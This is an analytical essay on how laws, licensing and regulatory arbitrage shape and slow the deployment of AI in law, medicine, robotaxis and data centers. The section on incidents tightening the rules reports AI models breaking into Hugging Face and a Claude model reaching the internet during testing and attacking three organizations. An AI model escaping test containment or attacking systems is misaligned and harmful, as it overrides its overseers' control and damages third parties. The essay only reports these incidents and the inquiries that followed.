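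AI text in complaints has kept growing despite these rules, though it might have grown faster without them. A judge can't easily tell who used a chatbot unless it made an obvious mistake, and punishment is rare. Charlotin's database listed only 24 self-represented people in the United States whom courts had fined or ordered to pay costs over AI use between mid-2023 and March 2026. The largest sum was more than $66,000, against a man who kept citing invented cases after apologizing for earlier ones, and he appealed.

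Judges can also limit how much work any one person creates for the courts. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Limiting irrelevant filings is more practical than banning AI, because a judge can see that a filing is irrelevant without knowing whether AI wrote it.

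Other courts accept that people will use chatbots and try to improve the results. Thomson Reuters Institute's *When courts meet GenAI* (2026) describes courts that explain how to use AI responsibly without endorsing any product. In Los Angeles, Stanford researchers are working with the Superior Court on AI that checks eviction cases for errors and on referrals to legal help for tenants. They plan to test both in real cases, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). Unlike the studies of federal filings, these trials could show whether tenants do better in court.

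Employers have tried both bans and approved tools. Samsung banned generative AI on company devices after its leak and introduced its own model later that year. A ban can keep a chatbot off the company's computers, but employees still have their phones, and those who break the rule have a reason to hide mistakes that AI caused. With an approved tool, the employer can negotiate how the vendor handles company data and see how staff use the tool. This works only if the tool is good enough that staff don't turn to their own. The defense official who found a personal Claude subscription far faster than government systems, for example, had an approved chatbot at work.

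## Moving across borders to avoid a rule

Companies can avoid a rule by operating from a country with looser rules while serving people in a stricter one. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage. A chatbot on a server in Iceland can answer a question from Ohio, but this approach works only if the output can cross the border and the recipient can use it without local legal recognition, such as a permit or a licensed person's signature.

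| Work | Can the output travel? | What a US recipient needs | Does relocation work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software code | Yes | Usually nothing | Yes |
| Scan reading | Yes | A final report from a licensed doctor | For a preliminary reading |
| Court filing | Yes | The signature of a lawyer or a self-represented litigant | For the draft |
| Prescription | Yes | An order from a licensed practitioner | No |
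| Taxi ride | No | Permission for the car to operate | Only for remote support staff |

A New York bank can usually run a program whose author lives abroad. A court filing can also be sent from abroad as text, but a foreign server can't supply the signature, even though signing takes seconds. A driverless taxi has to carry its passengers on local streets, although someone in another country can guide it remotely when its software requests help.

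### Scans read overnight in Sydney

American hospitals used this kind of relocation for radiology two decades ago. Nighthawk Radiology Services, then the leading US company in the field, had doctors in Sydney and Zurich read the hospitals' overnight emergency scans during the day. This let the hospitals avoid night shifts, but not licensing law, since the doctors were generally American-trained and held US licences. The doctor abroad gave a preliminary reading, which was enough for an emergency doctor to act on, and a radiologist at the hospital issued the final report the next day.

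Politicians in Washington and several states soon proposed measures that could have stopped emergency departments from hiring foreign reading services, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Medicare ER payment policies remain murky* (2004). An older law mattered more. It generally bars Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, from paying for services performed outside the United States. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, applied this to subcontracted work in *Services Not Provided Within United States* (2007). If a radiologist in India reads an American patient's scan, Medicare pays neither the radiologist nor the US facility for the reading.

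Medicare's payment rule depends on where the doctor is, not on the doctor's qualifications. AAPC, an association for medical billing staff, told a New York practice that it could not bill Medicare for a scan its senior radiologist had read while in Europe. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging observed that the rule also seemed to keep Nighthawk's Sydney and Zurich offices from issuing final readings for Medicare patients. The offices could still issue preliminary readings because US radiology practices paid for them and billed Medicare only for the final report. The rule was still in force in April 2024, with narrow exceptions for some hospital care in Canada and Mexico, according to the Social Security Administration's *Services Not Provided Within the United States* (2024).

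AI removes the original reason for sending scans abroad, which was to get them read overnight, because software in the US can read them at any hour. Moving the software overseas would not free it from American law, because the FDA regulates diagnostic software sold to US hospitals wherever the server is.

Moving the human reviewer abroad would be more tempting, because a radiologist in India could probably check an AI-drafted report for much less than an American would charge. But Medicare wouldn't pay for the check, even if the radiologist had a US licence. The precedent suggests that AI will take over preliminary readings while radiologists in the United States keep signing the final reports, at least for Medicare patients. Private insurers can set other terms, and patients can send their own scans to a doctor or chatbot abroad if they pay for the opinion themselves.

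### Robotaxi assistants in the Philippines

When a driverless car encounters a confusing situation, its software can request advice from a remote worker. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo disclosed that about 70 of these assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half of the assistants are in the Philippines, but the staff who handle collisions and other complex events are all in the United States.

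Waymo said it used both local and foreign staff because it needed to operate around the clock as it expanded worldwide. It didn't mention wages, which are much lower in the Philippines and probably explain part of the choice. Avoiding regulation doesn't explain the choice, because no federal standard governed remote assistance.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that Waymo was the only one of seven companies questioned that used remote assistants overseas. Markey's staff objected that these assistants have Philippine rather than US driver's licences, and that a signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel between them and a car, against 150 for US assistants. The extra tenth of a second probably matters little, because the car keeps driving itself while it waits and an answer takes seconds anyway. Bad advice is a more serious problem. Federal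 investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information, though Markey's staff did not establish where that assistant was.

California legislators tried to bring the jobs back. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an early version of the bill required all remote assistants to be in the United States and hold California licences. It also required one assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis. With all of its estimated 2,100 California cars in service, Waymo would have needed about 700 people on duty, ten times the number it had on duty worldwide in February.

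The final law, signed in September 2026, is much weaker. It requires "remote drivers" to be in the United States from July 2028, according to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). Waymo says its assistants advise the car and never drive it, so the location rule probably doesn't apply to its staff in the Philippines.

Congress may be stricter with driverless trucks. A pending transportation bill would require their remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers to be in the United States, as Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains. The trucking company Bot Auto has already promised to keep its remote assistants there, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*. Such a rule would be fairly easy to enforce, because a company needs permission to operate its vehicles and regulators can inspect its staffing records.

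### Clinics and computing abroad

In 2025 the Shanghai company Synyi AI opened a trial clinic in Saudi Arabia with a local hospital group. The company's AI questioned patients and proposed treatments for about 30 conditions, mostly respiratory, and a human doctor approved each plan. Chinese rules from 2022 forbid AI to generate prescriptions automatically, which may have been one reason to start abroad. But the Saudi clinic also had a doctor approve treatments, and the company gained a partner and access to a wealthy market.

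Utah's pilots are designed to go further than the Saudi trial by eventually dropping the doctor's advance approval. The Gulf is therefore not clearly ahead of the United States, and China is stricter on this point than Utah. A foreign trial gives a company no right to treat Americans, but the FDA accepts foreign clinical studies as evidence for medical devices if they meet its standards for ethics and data quality.

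Data centers can move across borders to avoid a rule because customers can use computing from abroad, and most need no local approval to do so. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and began to allow a limited number again in 2022. Developers turned to Johor, across the border in Malaysia. Its data center capacity, including projects planned but not yet built, grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,000 by 2024. Regulation clearly pushed developers there, though land and power were also cheaper.

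The motives for building in the Gulf are more mixed. The United Arab Emirates is developing a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 gigawatts, with OpenAI as a customer. The country offers cheap energy and state money as well as fast approval. The project avoids local American permits, but it still needs US federal export licences for its chips. There is little evidence so far that local opposition to American data centers has pushed many projects overseas.

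Chinese companies have moved computing work abroad to avoid those same export controls. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that engineers from China had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips, and trained AI models on the data they had brought. They could then take the finished models home. Carrying data abroad in suitcases makes sense only if the chips are hard to get in China, so cost can't explain the arrangement.

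### Products withheld from Europe

Sometimes a company stays out of a market and its customers cross the border instead. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. At least 11 percent, or about 40 models, reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, according to Euronews (2026). Some delays were short. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in Europe in late February 2025 (Euronews, 2025).

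GovAI had to judge the reasons for these delays from public sources, and companies have an incentive to blame regulators. Bill Echikson, who studies technology policy, suggests in *Innovation Gap* (Burke, 2025) that companies are uncertain about fines but may also be making a political point.

Apple's latest dispute shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a rule from a company's own choice. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires Apple to support rival assistants. Regulators rejected Apple's proposals, including a plan to phase in changes over 18 months, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026). The law is very likely a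 real cause, because Siri AI will be available on Macs, which are outside the law's strictest duties. But Apple could comply by giving rivals the access it considers unsafe.

People who want a product withheld from their country can use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country. Burke reports that Europeans increasingly do this but gives no figures. The best evidence comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 after the privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about 50 percent for two business days and then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass blocks rose significantly, as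 did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

Other estimates of the damage differ. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7 percent. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that less experienced developers at first produced more and better work during the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT had distracted them. All three papers found signs that Italians looked for ways around the block, and *Beyond Code* shows that VPN searches returned to normal once the ban ended. None could measure how many people reached ChatGPT through a VPN.

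VPNs help individuals much more than companies. Many employers prohibit them on work devices, as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* notes. A German bank also can't safely build a service on an account that depends on a false location, because the vendor could close the account at any time.

### Laws that follow the customer

Legislators can base a rule on where the customer is instead of where the company is. The EU AI Act covers suppliers and users of AI outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. Suppose a company in Frankfurt hires an American firm to screen job applicants, and the firm runs its software in Texas and emails back a shortlist. The Act still covers the firm, because the Frankfurt company uses the shortlist. Nobody has tested this for hiring software, since most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet.

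Laws can be hard to enforce against a company with no office in the places where they apply. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, including many of Europeans. Privacy authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total, but the company has no European office, and the privacy group noyb complained in 2025 that the authorities had failed to enforce the penalties. A law that applies wherever the customer is works much better against Google or OpenAI, which have European revenue and staff that they don't want to lose.

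Regulators can also act through the companies between a foreign developer and its users. Apple and Google run the main app stores outside China, so removing an app from both makes it much harder to find. Stores also tie accounts to a country and often ask for a local payment method, which a VPN doesn't supply. These controls do little against a free service that works in a web browser.

### Bans on DeepSeek

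DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became popular worldwide in January 2025 with a free chatbot that stored users' data in China. Within days, Italy's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February, but people could still use the website or a copy they had already installed. Even so, the suspension gave South Korea's regulator enough leverage to get DeepSeek to revise its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean stores in April.

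Australia, Taiwan and several US states banned DeepSeek from government devices. These bans are easier to enforce because the agency controls the device.

None of these measures removed the model itself. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can download and run it without contacting a server in China. Microsoft offered R1 on its own cloud within days, although it forbids its employees to use DeepSeek's app. These positions are consistent if the concern is where the data goes. Running the model on another company's servers doesn't address concerns about its behavior, since a hidden flaw or political bias would be copied with the weights.

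A government can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, but hardware limits who can run them. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each need about 671 gigabytes of memory, around 40 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Smaller versions run on a laptop but are less capable. A national ban could keep most households from using the full model by stopping cloud companies from offering it, though it would also have to block foreign clouds.

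Developers can restrict open models through licences too. Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. More precisely, the licence denies people and companies based in the EU the right to use the models directly, but lets them use products that others have built with the models. Large companies will probably follow the licence, but a hobbyist can ignore it with little risk.

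A downloaded model can run without a foreign server, but it still needs legal recognition. A clinic could run R1 on its own computers and would still need a licensed doctor to sign the prescriptions.

### Leaving a market or changing everywhere

There is little systematic evidence on how often companies move AI work to avoid regulation. GovAI's data show where companies launched models, not where they developed them. The closest comparison may be a study of the Google Play store by the economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, who found that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, led about a third of apps to leave and roughly halved the number of new ones. Those losses are a drawback of regulation, but they aren't evidence that the developers moved.

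Strict rules can also spread to countries that never adopted them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. A company that can't afford to give up the EU market may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make two versions of its product. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide in 2018, and Apple put the charging port required by the EU on iPhones everywhere in 2023.

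EU rules on AI are less likely to affect users elsewhere if a company can separate its European product from the rest. Apple can switch off Siri AI in one region, so the Digital Markets Act has not changed the assistant that Americans get. Training a large model twice would cost far more than switching off a feature. EU requirements on how developers document training data or test a model for dangerous abilities are therefore more likely to affect users elsewhere, unless the developer keeps the model out of Europe.

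## How fast rules change under crisis and competition

A company that can't move its work abroad can wait for the rule at home to change. Such changes have taken from four days to 18 years. For each case, the table gives the time between an event that put pressure on officials and the legal change that followed.

| Case | Trigger | Legal change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA authorizes the first US coronavirus test | Public health emergency, January 31, 2020 | February 4, 2020 | 4 days |
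| Arizona suspends Uber's self-driving tests | Fatal crash, March 18, 2018 | March 26, 2018 | 8 days |
| Medicare pays for video visits from home | Public health emergency, January 31, 2020 | March 17, 2020 | 46 days |
| US allows remote prescribing of controlled substances | Public health emergency, January 31, 2020 | March 2020 | At most 2 months |
| Texas exempts legal software | Court ban, January 1999 | June 1999 | 5 months |
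| EU postpones its high-risk AI duties | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Summer 2026 | Under 9 months |
| Ukraine approves its battlefield software, Delta | Invasion, February 24, 2022 | February 2023 | 11 months |
| Colorado stops prosecuting some legal technology | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | September 2025 | 34 months |
| Federal law on driverless cars | First bill passes the House, September 2017 | None by December 2026 | More than 9 years |
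| Permanent US rule on remote prescribing | Statute of October 2008 | December 2026 | 18 years |

The starting points for measuring how fast rules change are debatable. Companies had complained about the EU's AI Act long before the European Commission proposed a delay, and lawyers had argued about legal software for decades before ChatGPT.

### Why the fast cases were fast

Two of the rows come from the same statute. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 generally requires a doctor to examine a patient in person before prescribing a controlled substance over the internet, but it lists seven exceptions. One applies during a public health emergency, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used it in March 2020. Another lets the agency create a special registration for doctors who prescribe remotely. DEA (2026) announced that registration on December 2, 2026.

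The DEA took weeks to use one exception and 18 years to use the other, though both were in the same law and covered the same subject. The formal procedure explains little of the gap. According to the DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), the agency proposed the rule in January 2025, received 6,475 comments and finished in under two years. It had not proposed one in the previous 16 years, although Congress had set a deadline in 2019.

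The FDA also had emergency powers already. It can authorize tests and devices that have not gone through the usual review once the health secretary declares that an emergency justifies doing so. Medicare needed a new law, because it normally paid for video visits only if the patient was in a rural area and joined from a clinic. Congress gave the health secretary power to waive those limits on March 6, 2020, with three votes against in both chambers combined.

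Hardly anyone had a reason to object, because doctors had closed their offices and video visits let them keep treating and billing patients. The US health department reported that Medicare patients had about 840,000 telehealth visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020.

Ukraine's cabinet passed a resolution approving Delta, a system that shows commanders enemy positions on a live map. It also let the army keep Delta's data on servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. Soldiers had already used Delta throughout 2022, so the approval mostly formalized existing practice. The government also simplified its approval of new drones in 2023. Even in a war for national survival, formal approval of Delta took much longer than the American telehealth waivers, perhaps because soldiers were already using the system without it.

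The slow cases lacked this urgency. The House passed its first driverless-car bill in 2017 without a recorded vote, but the Senate never voted on its own version. Trial lawyers and safety groups opposed the Senate bill, and the people whose lives safer cars might have saved had no way to know they were among them.

Federal agencies have moved faster by granting waivers, but their ordinary rulemaking is slow too. Covington reports that NHTSA, the federal car-safety agency, issued 14 rules in June 2026 to remove obsolete text from its regulations, more than a year after proposing them. The same month, it withdrew a voluntary program for driverless cars that the Biden administration had proposed in its last days. A change of president can therefore mean that rulemaking has to start over.

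Colorado's attorney regulation office could decide on its own, without asking the legislature, not to prosecute legal technology companies, but it still took 34 months. Nobody had lost a service they already had, since people who couldn't afford a lawyer before ChatGPT still couldn't afford one afterwards. In Texas, a court banned a program that people were already buying, and the legislature reversed the result within five months, even though there was no emergency. Officials seem to act faster when people lose a service than when they never had it, though two cases are weak evidence.

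### Which pandemic relaxations lasted

Medicare's telehealth waivers are still temporary. They lapsed on January 30, 2026, and Congress restored them retroactively, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*. The gap lasted four days. ACP, a professional body for internists, warns its members in *Expiration of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities* that the waivers will expire again after December 31, 2027, unless Congress acts. The law that restored the waivers also extended until September 2030 a program that lets hospitals treat acutely ill patients at home, according to Baker Donelson's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended for Several More Years*.

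By the end of 2027, Medicare's emergency measure will have lasted almost eight years. Patients have come to depend on it, so letting it expire at any deadline is politically hard. The DEA faced similar pressure over remote prescribing of controlled substances such as Adderall and Xanax. In *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026), a psychiatrist says that if it ended, a patient in rural Nevada might have to drive six hours to keep getting treatment.

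The DEA extended its emergency policy four times before it wrote the permanent rule, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new rule is stricter than the emergency policy:

- A doctor needs a special registration, plus another for each state where they treat patients under it.
- Only certain specialists, such as psychiatrists, can prescribe the more tightly controlled drugs, including Adderall.
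- The doctor must check databases of past prescriptions in the patient's state, their own, and any other state where the patient seems likely to fill the prescription.

The DEA proposed a check of every state's database but dropped it as unworkable. *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that telehealth lobbyists still say parts of the rule could reduce access. Doctors have time to adjust, because the old policy runs alongside the new one until August 15, 2027, and some reporting duties do not start until 2032.

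The FDA reversed one relaxation of its Covid-19 testing rules within seven weeks. On March 16, 2020, it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, without its authorization. Companies only had to check the tests themselves and notify the agency. More than 100 tests reached the market, and many were inaccurate. On May 4, the FDA told companies to apply for authorization within ten business days. Two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the March policy had been flawed.

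Other relaxations expired. In April 2020 the FDA stopped requiring clearance for many apps that treat psychiatric conditions, and it ended that policy in November 2023. States also let doctors licensed elsewhere treat their residents remotely, and most of those waivers had ended by 2023.

Medicare's waivers gave local doctors a new way to be paid, while the licence waivers let doctors from other states compete with them. If the same holds for AI, a rule that lets doctors bill for AI-assisted work will be easier to keep than one that lets software compete with them.

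### The race with China

Competition with China has been a standard argument for looser AI rules in Washington since at least 2021. That year, a commission set up by Congress warned that the United States was unprepared to compete in AI. The commission recommended that lawmakers consider making existing rules more flexible, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

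In 2025 federal politicians used the argument against state laws. Senator Ted Cruz led an attempt to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from that summer's budget bill. Cruz said afterwards that the idea was "not at all dead," according to Built In. President Trump signed an executive order on the subject on December 11, 2025, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Update* (2026). In the order, he described AI as a race with adversaries that American companies could win only if free of cumbersome regulation.

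Trump told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act lose force where they conflict with federal regulation.

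Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replies that neither the president nor the FTC can override state laws this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). His claim about the president is well supported, because an executive order cannot override a state law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. The FTC's theory is at least tied to a statute, but no court has accepted it.

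Pressure can weaken a law before any court rules on it. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based mainly on notices to consumers. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original, but no judge had ruled yet. The governor had signed the act with reservations in 2024, and the legislature had postponed it in August 2025, before Trump's order, so federal pressure probably added to existing doubts.

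### Preemption in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed in July, would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, undergo audits and report serious incidents. Obernolte said it would keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lawmakers can therefore cite international competition to justify new federal rules as well as the removal of state ones.

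Congress has moved slowly on both. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17.

The November elections have changed the debate over federal preemption of state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption," under which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. This would give up much of what supporters of preemption wanted. Obernolte and his cosponsors had promised to avoid a patchwork of state rules, but a federal minimum would leave every stricter state law in place.

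Even the July version of the bill would do little to let AI practice medicine or law. It would stop states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would preserve laws of general application and state rules for those who deploy and use AI. Laws against practicing medicine or law without a license apply to everyone, so they would very likely survive.

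The argument that regulation will help China win the AI race is also weaker against licensing than against rules on developing models. China forbids AI from generating prescriptions automatically, so an American state that does the same does not give China a lead in automated medicine.

### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The EU has delayed rules partly out of fear of falling behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028 instead of August 2026.

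Besides competition, another reason for the delay was that the bodies that write Europe's technical standards were late. Companies would have had to comply before anyone had told them in detail how. The Commission originally wanted the duties to begin once the standards were ready, with the present dates as the latest possible start. The fixed dates give companies more certainty, but the EU will face the same problem if the standards are still missing in late 2027.

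A postponement is easier to pass than a repeal because the rule's supporters can tell themselves they have kept it. The European Commission's powers to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models were not delayed and took effect on August 2, 2026.

### States that compete by waiving rules

American states also compete for AI companies, and a waiver is usually quicker than a new law. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that this speed makes sandboxes a good fit for AI, because legislatures can be slow to change statutes. But Utah's legislature moved quickly to expand its own program in 2026. According to the Better Utah Institute, the bill went from introduction to the governor's signature in 55 days, with no floor votes against it in either chamber.

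| State | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Utah | Waivers for AI companies, for 12 months with a possible 12 more |
| Texas | Waivers for AI companies, for three years with a possible extension |
| Wyoming | Sandboxes for financial technology and medical innovation, but none specifically for AI |
| Arizona | The first state sandbox for financial technology, from 2018 |

ETO's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2* compares the Utah and Texas programs. The Texas program gives companies more time to recover their costs than Utah's, but they must report every quarter on how well the system works and what users think of it, and show that they comply with federal AI law. The Texas program began on January 1, 2026, under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program*, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

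These programs may also help a state avoid conflict with the federal government. The law firm Polsinelli suggests in *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* that the Utah and Texas programs could satisfy the Trump administration's demand for minimally burdensome rules. It also describes two agreements Utah made before the prescription pilots, one with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers, and one with Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

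Deployment can be slow even when a state waives rules quickly. Utah created its program in March 2024 and signed its agreement with Doctronic 19 months later. More than a year after that, a human practitioner still approved every renewal (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). The pace of agreements has also been modest, with at least seven companies signing since 2024.

States are adding rules at the same time. Tanner reports that legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that governors had signed 33 of them by the end of July. Some of these bills help AI companies, so the total does not measure how much states have tightened their rules.

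In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company had refused to get a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed the company and advertised the state's light regulation. On March 18, 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days later but left the state's light regulation in place. He did not suspend Waymo, which began a paid service near Phoenix that December.

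### When incidents tighten the rules

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' answers.

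The Commission could fine the companies up to 3 percent of yearly sales, but its case is uncertain. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during tests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

In the United States, the FTC began its own inquiry that summer. CBS News said in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it did not have to wait for an AI law.

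Congress passed nothing comparable. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On September 29, leading AI executives instead signed a safety accord with Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it may face criticism but no fine.

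These inquiries enforce existing law and have not yet produced a new rule. When tightening requires a new law, it can be as slow as loosening. Ryan Haight died in 2001, at 18, after taking Vicodin from an online pharmacy, prescribed by a doctor who had never examined him. Congress passed the Ryan Haight Act seven years later.

### A rule of thumb

The cases suggest that rules change within weeks if an official already has the power to act and will be blamed for waiting. If legislators must act, a visible loss can still bring change within months, as it did in Texas. Without such pressure, change tends to take years, even when one agency could make it alone. For example, the DEA had its power for 18 years, and Colorado's office needed no new law.

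This fits the table well, partly because the table contains famous cases. People are more likely to remember measures adopted quickly in an emergency than rules that stayed in place through it, such as Medicare's refusal to pay for most care performed abroad. Failed bills are also easy to overlook. Sandbox proposals in Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Ohio did not pass in 2025, according to Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI*, and a list of states that waive rules would leave them out.

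An emergency can also make a rule stricter. Hospital laboratories could normally develop and use their own tests without the FDA's permission. After the emergency declaration of February 4, 2020, the agency required them to get authorization for coronavirus tests, under the same emergency power that produced the fastest approval in the table. The official test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention turned out to be faulty, and many laboratories that might have supplied alternatives had to wait. The FDA relaxed the requirement on February 29, after the virus had been spreading in the country for weeks.

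A fairer test would start with every rule that companies or hospitals asked officials to suspend in 2020, and record how many were suspended, how quickly, and how many were later reinstated. The ten cases here can suggest what makes rules change quickly, but they can't show how likely the next crisis is to remove any particular barrier to AI.

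## How much these barriers could slow AI's effects

Nobody has measured how much delay these barriers cause in total, but a short formula gives a first limit. Suppose that people must do a share *g* of some work at their usual speed, and that AI does the rest *s* times faster. Then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*g* + (1 − *g*) ÷ *s*)

If AI finishes its part instantly, the second term is zero and the speed-up is 1/*g*. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the idea to computers in 1967. About a fifth of American workers hold a licence. If AI could do none of their work, *g* would be 0.2 and the speed-up could be at most fivefold. Making AI faster would soon add little, because an AI ten times as fast as people would already give a speed-up of 3.6 times, and one a hundred times as fast would give 4.8.

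### Why a fifth doesn't simply mean five times

Licensed workers do many things that the law doesn't reserve for them. If we assume that reserved acts take up a third of their time, *g* falls to about 0.07 and the limit rises to 15 times.

Rules that set a ratio are easier to put into the formula. Rinehart mentions that Rhode Island requires grocery stores to keep one staffed checkout open for every three self-checkouts. A store that once needed four cashiers for four lanes still needs one, so self-checkout can reduce cashier labor by at most a factor of four, however good the machines become.

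Counting working hours also misses time spent waiting. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of new medicines, where AI may speed up discovery but clinical trials still take years. If discovery took four years and trials took six, instant discovery would cut the total from ten years to six, a speed-up of only 1.7 times, even if the trials used few of the scientists' working hours. And if AI found ten times as many promising drugs, their trials would compete for the same hospitals and volunteers.

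For a whole economy, the fivefold limit also depends on people being able to change jobs. Suppose everyone wants licensed and unlicensed services in the same proportions as before. AI can multiply the unlicensed services, but the licensed fifth of the workforce is already busy. Total output could grow fivefold only if the other four-fifths of workers qualified as nurses, lawyers and teachers, which would take years, and output would hardly grow until they did.

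In practice people switch to substitutes, as the Arkansas homeowner did when a chatbot wrote her petition. Economists often assume that people keep spending the same share of their money on each kind of service. If a fifth goes to licensed work *L* and the rest to other work *U*, then:

total output = *L*^0.2 × *U*^0.8

A hundredfold increase in *U* now raises total output about 40 times, even if *L* doesn't grow. With no substitution, the same increase wouldn't raise output at all. The licensing figure alone therefore isn't enough to estimate the total delay. How readily people will accept a substitute for a lawyer or a doctor matters at least as much.

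### Decades or a few years

Many people now expect very capable AI soon but disagree about what will follow. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many of those who worry less about catastrophe expect AI to take a long time to transform the physical world. She suggests making the disagreement concrete by asking how many years of progress, at the old rate, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make each year if AI could do all their intellectual work. An answer of two would imply that experiments, factories and permissions still set the pace, and 50 that they hardly matter.

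In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. They reason that the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products each have separate limits on how fast they can happen.

Their argument about dangerous work rests more on reliability than on law. Prospect reports that they studied hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis and that these systems often failed in real use. It says they also point to the many unusual situations that delayed self-driving cars. The car example now supports their argument less well, because Waymo handles those situations well enough to carry passengers in 14 cities, and a legal clause about steering wheels keeps it from removing the driver in New York.

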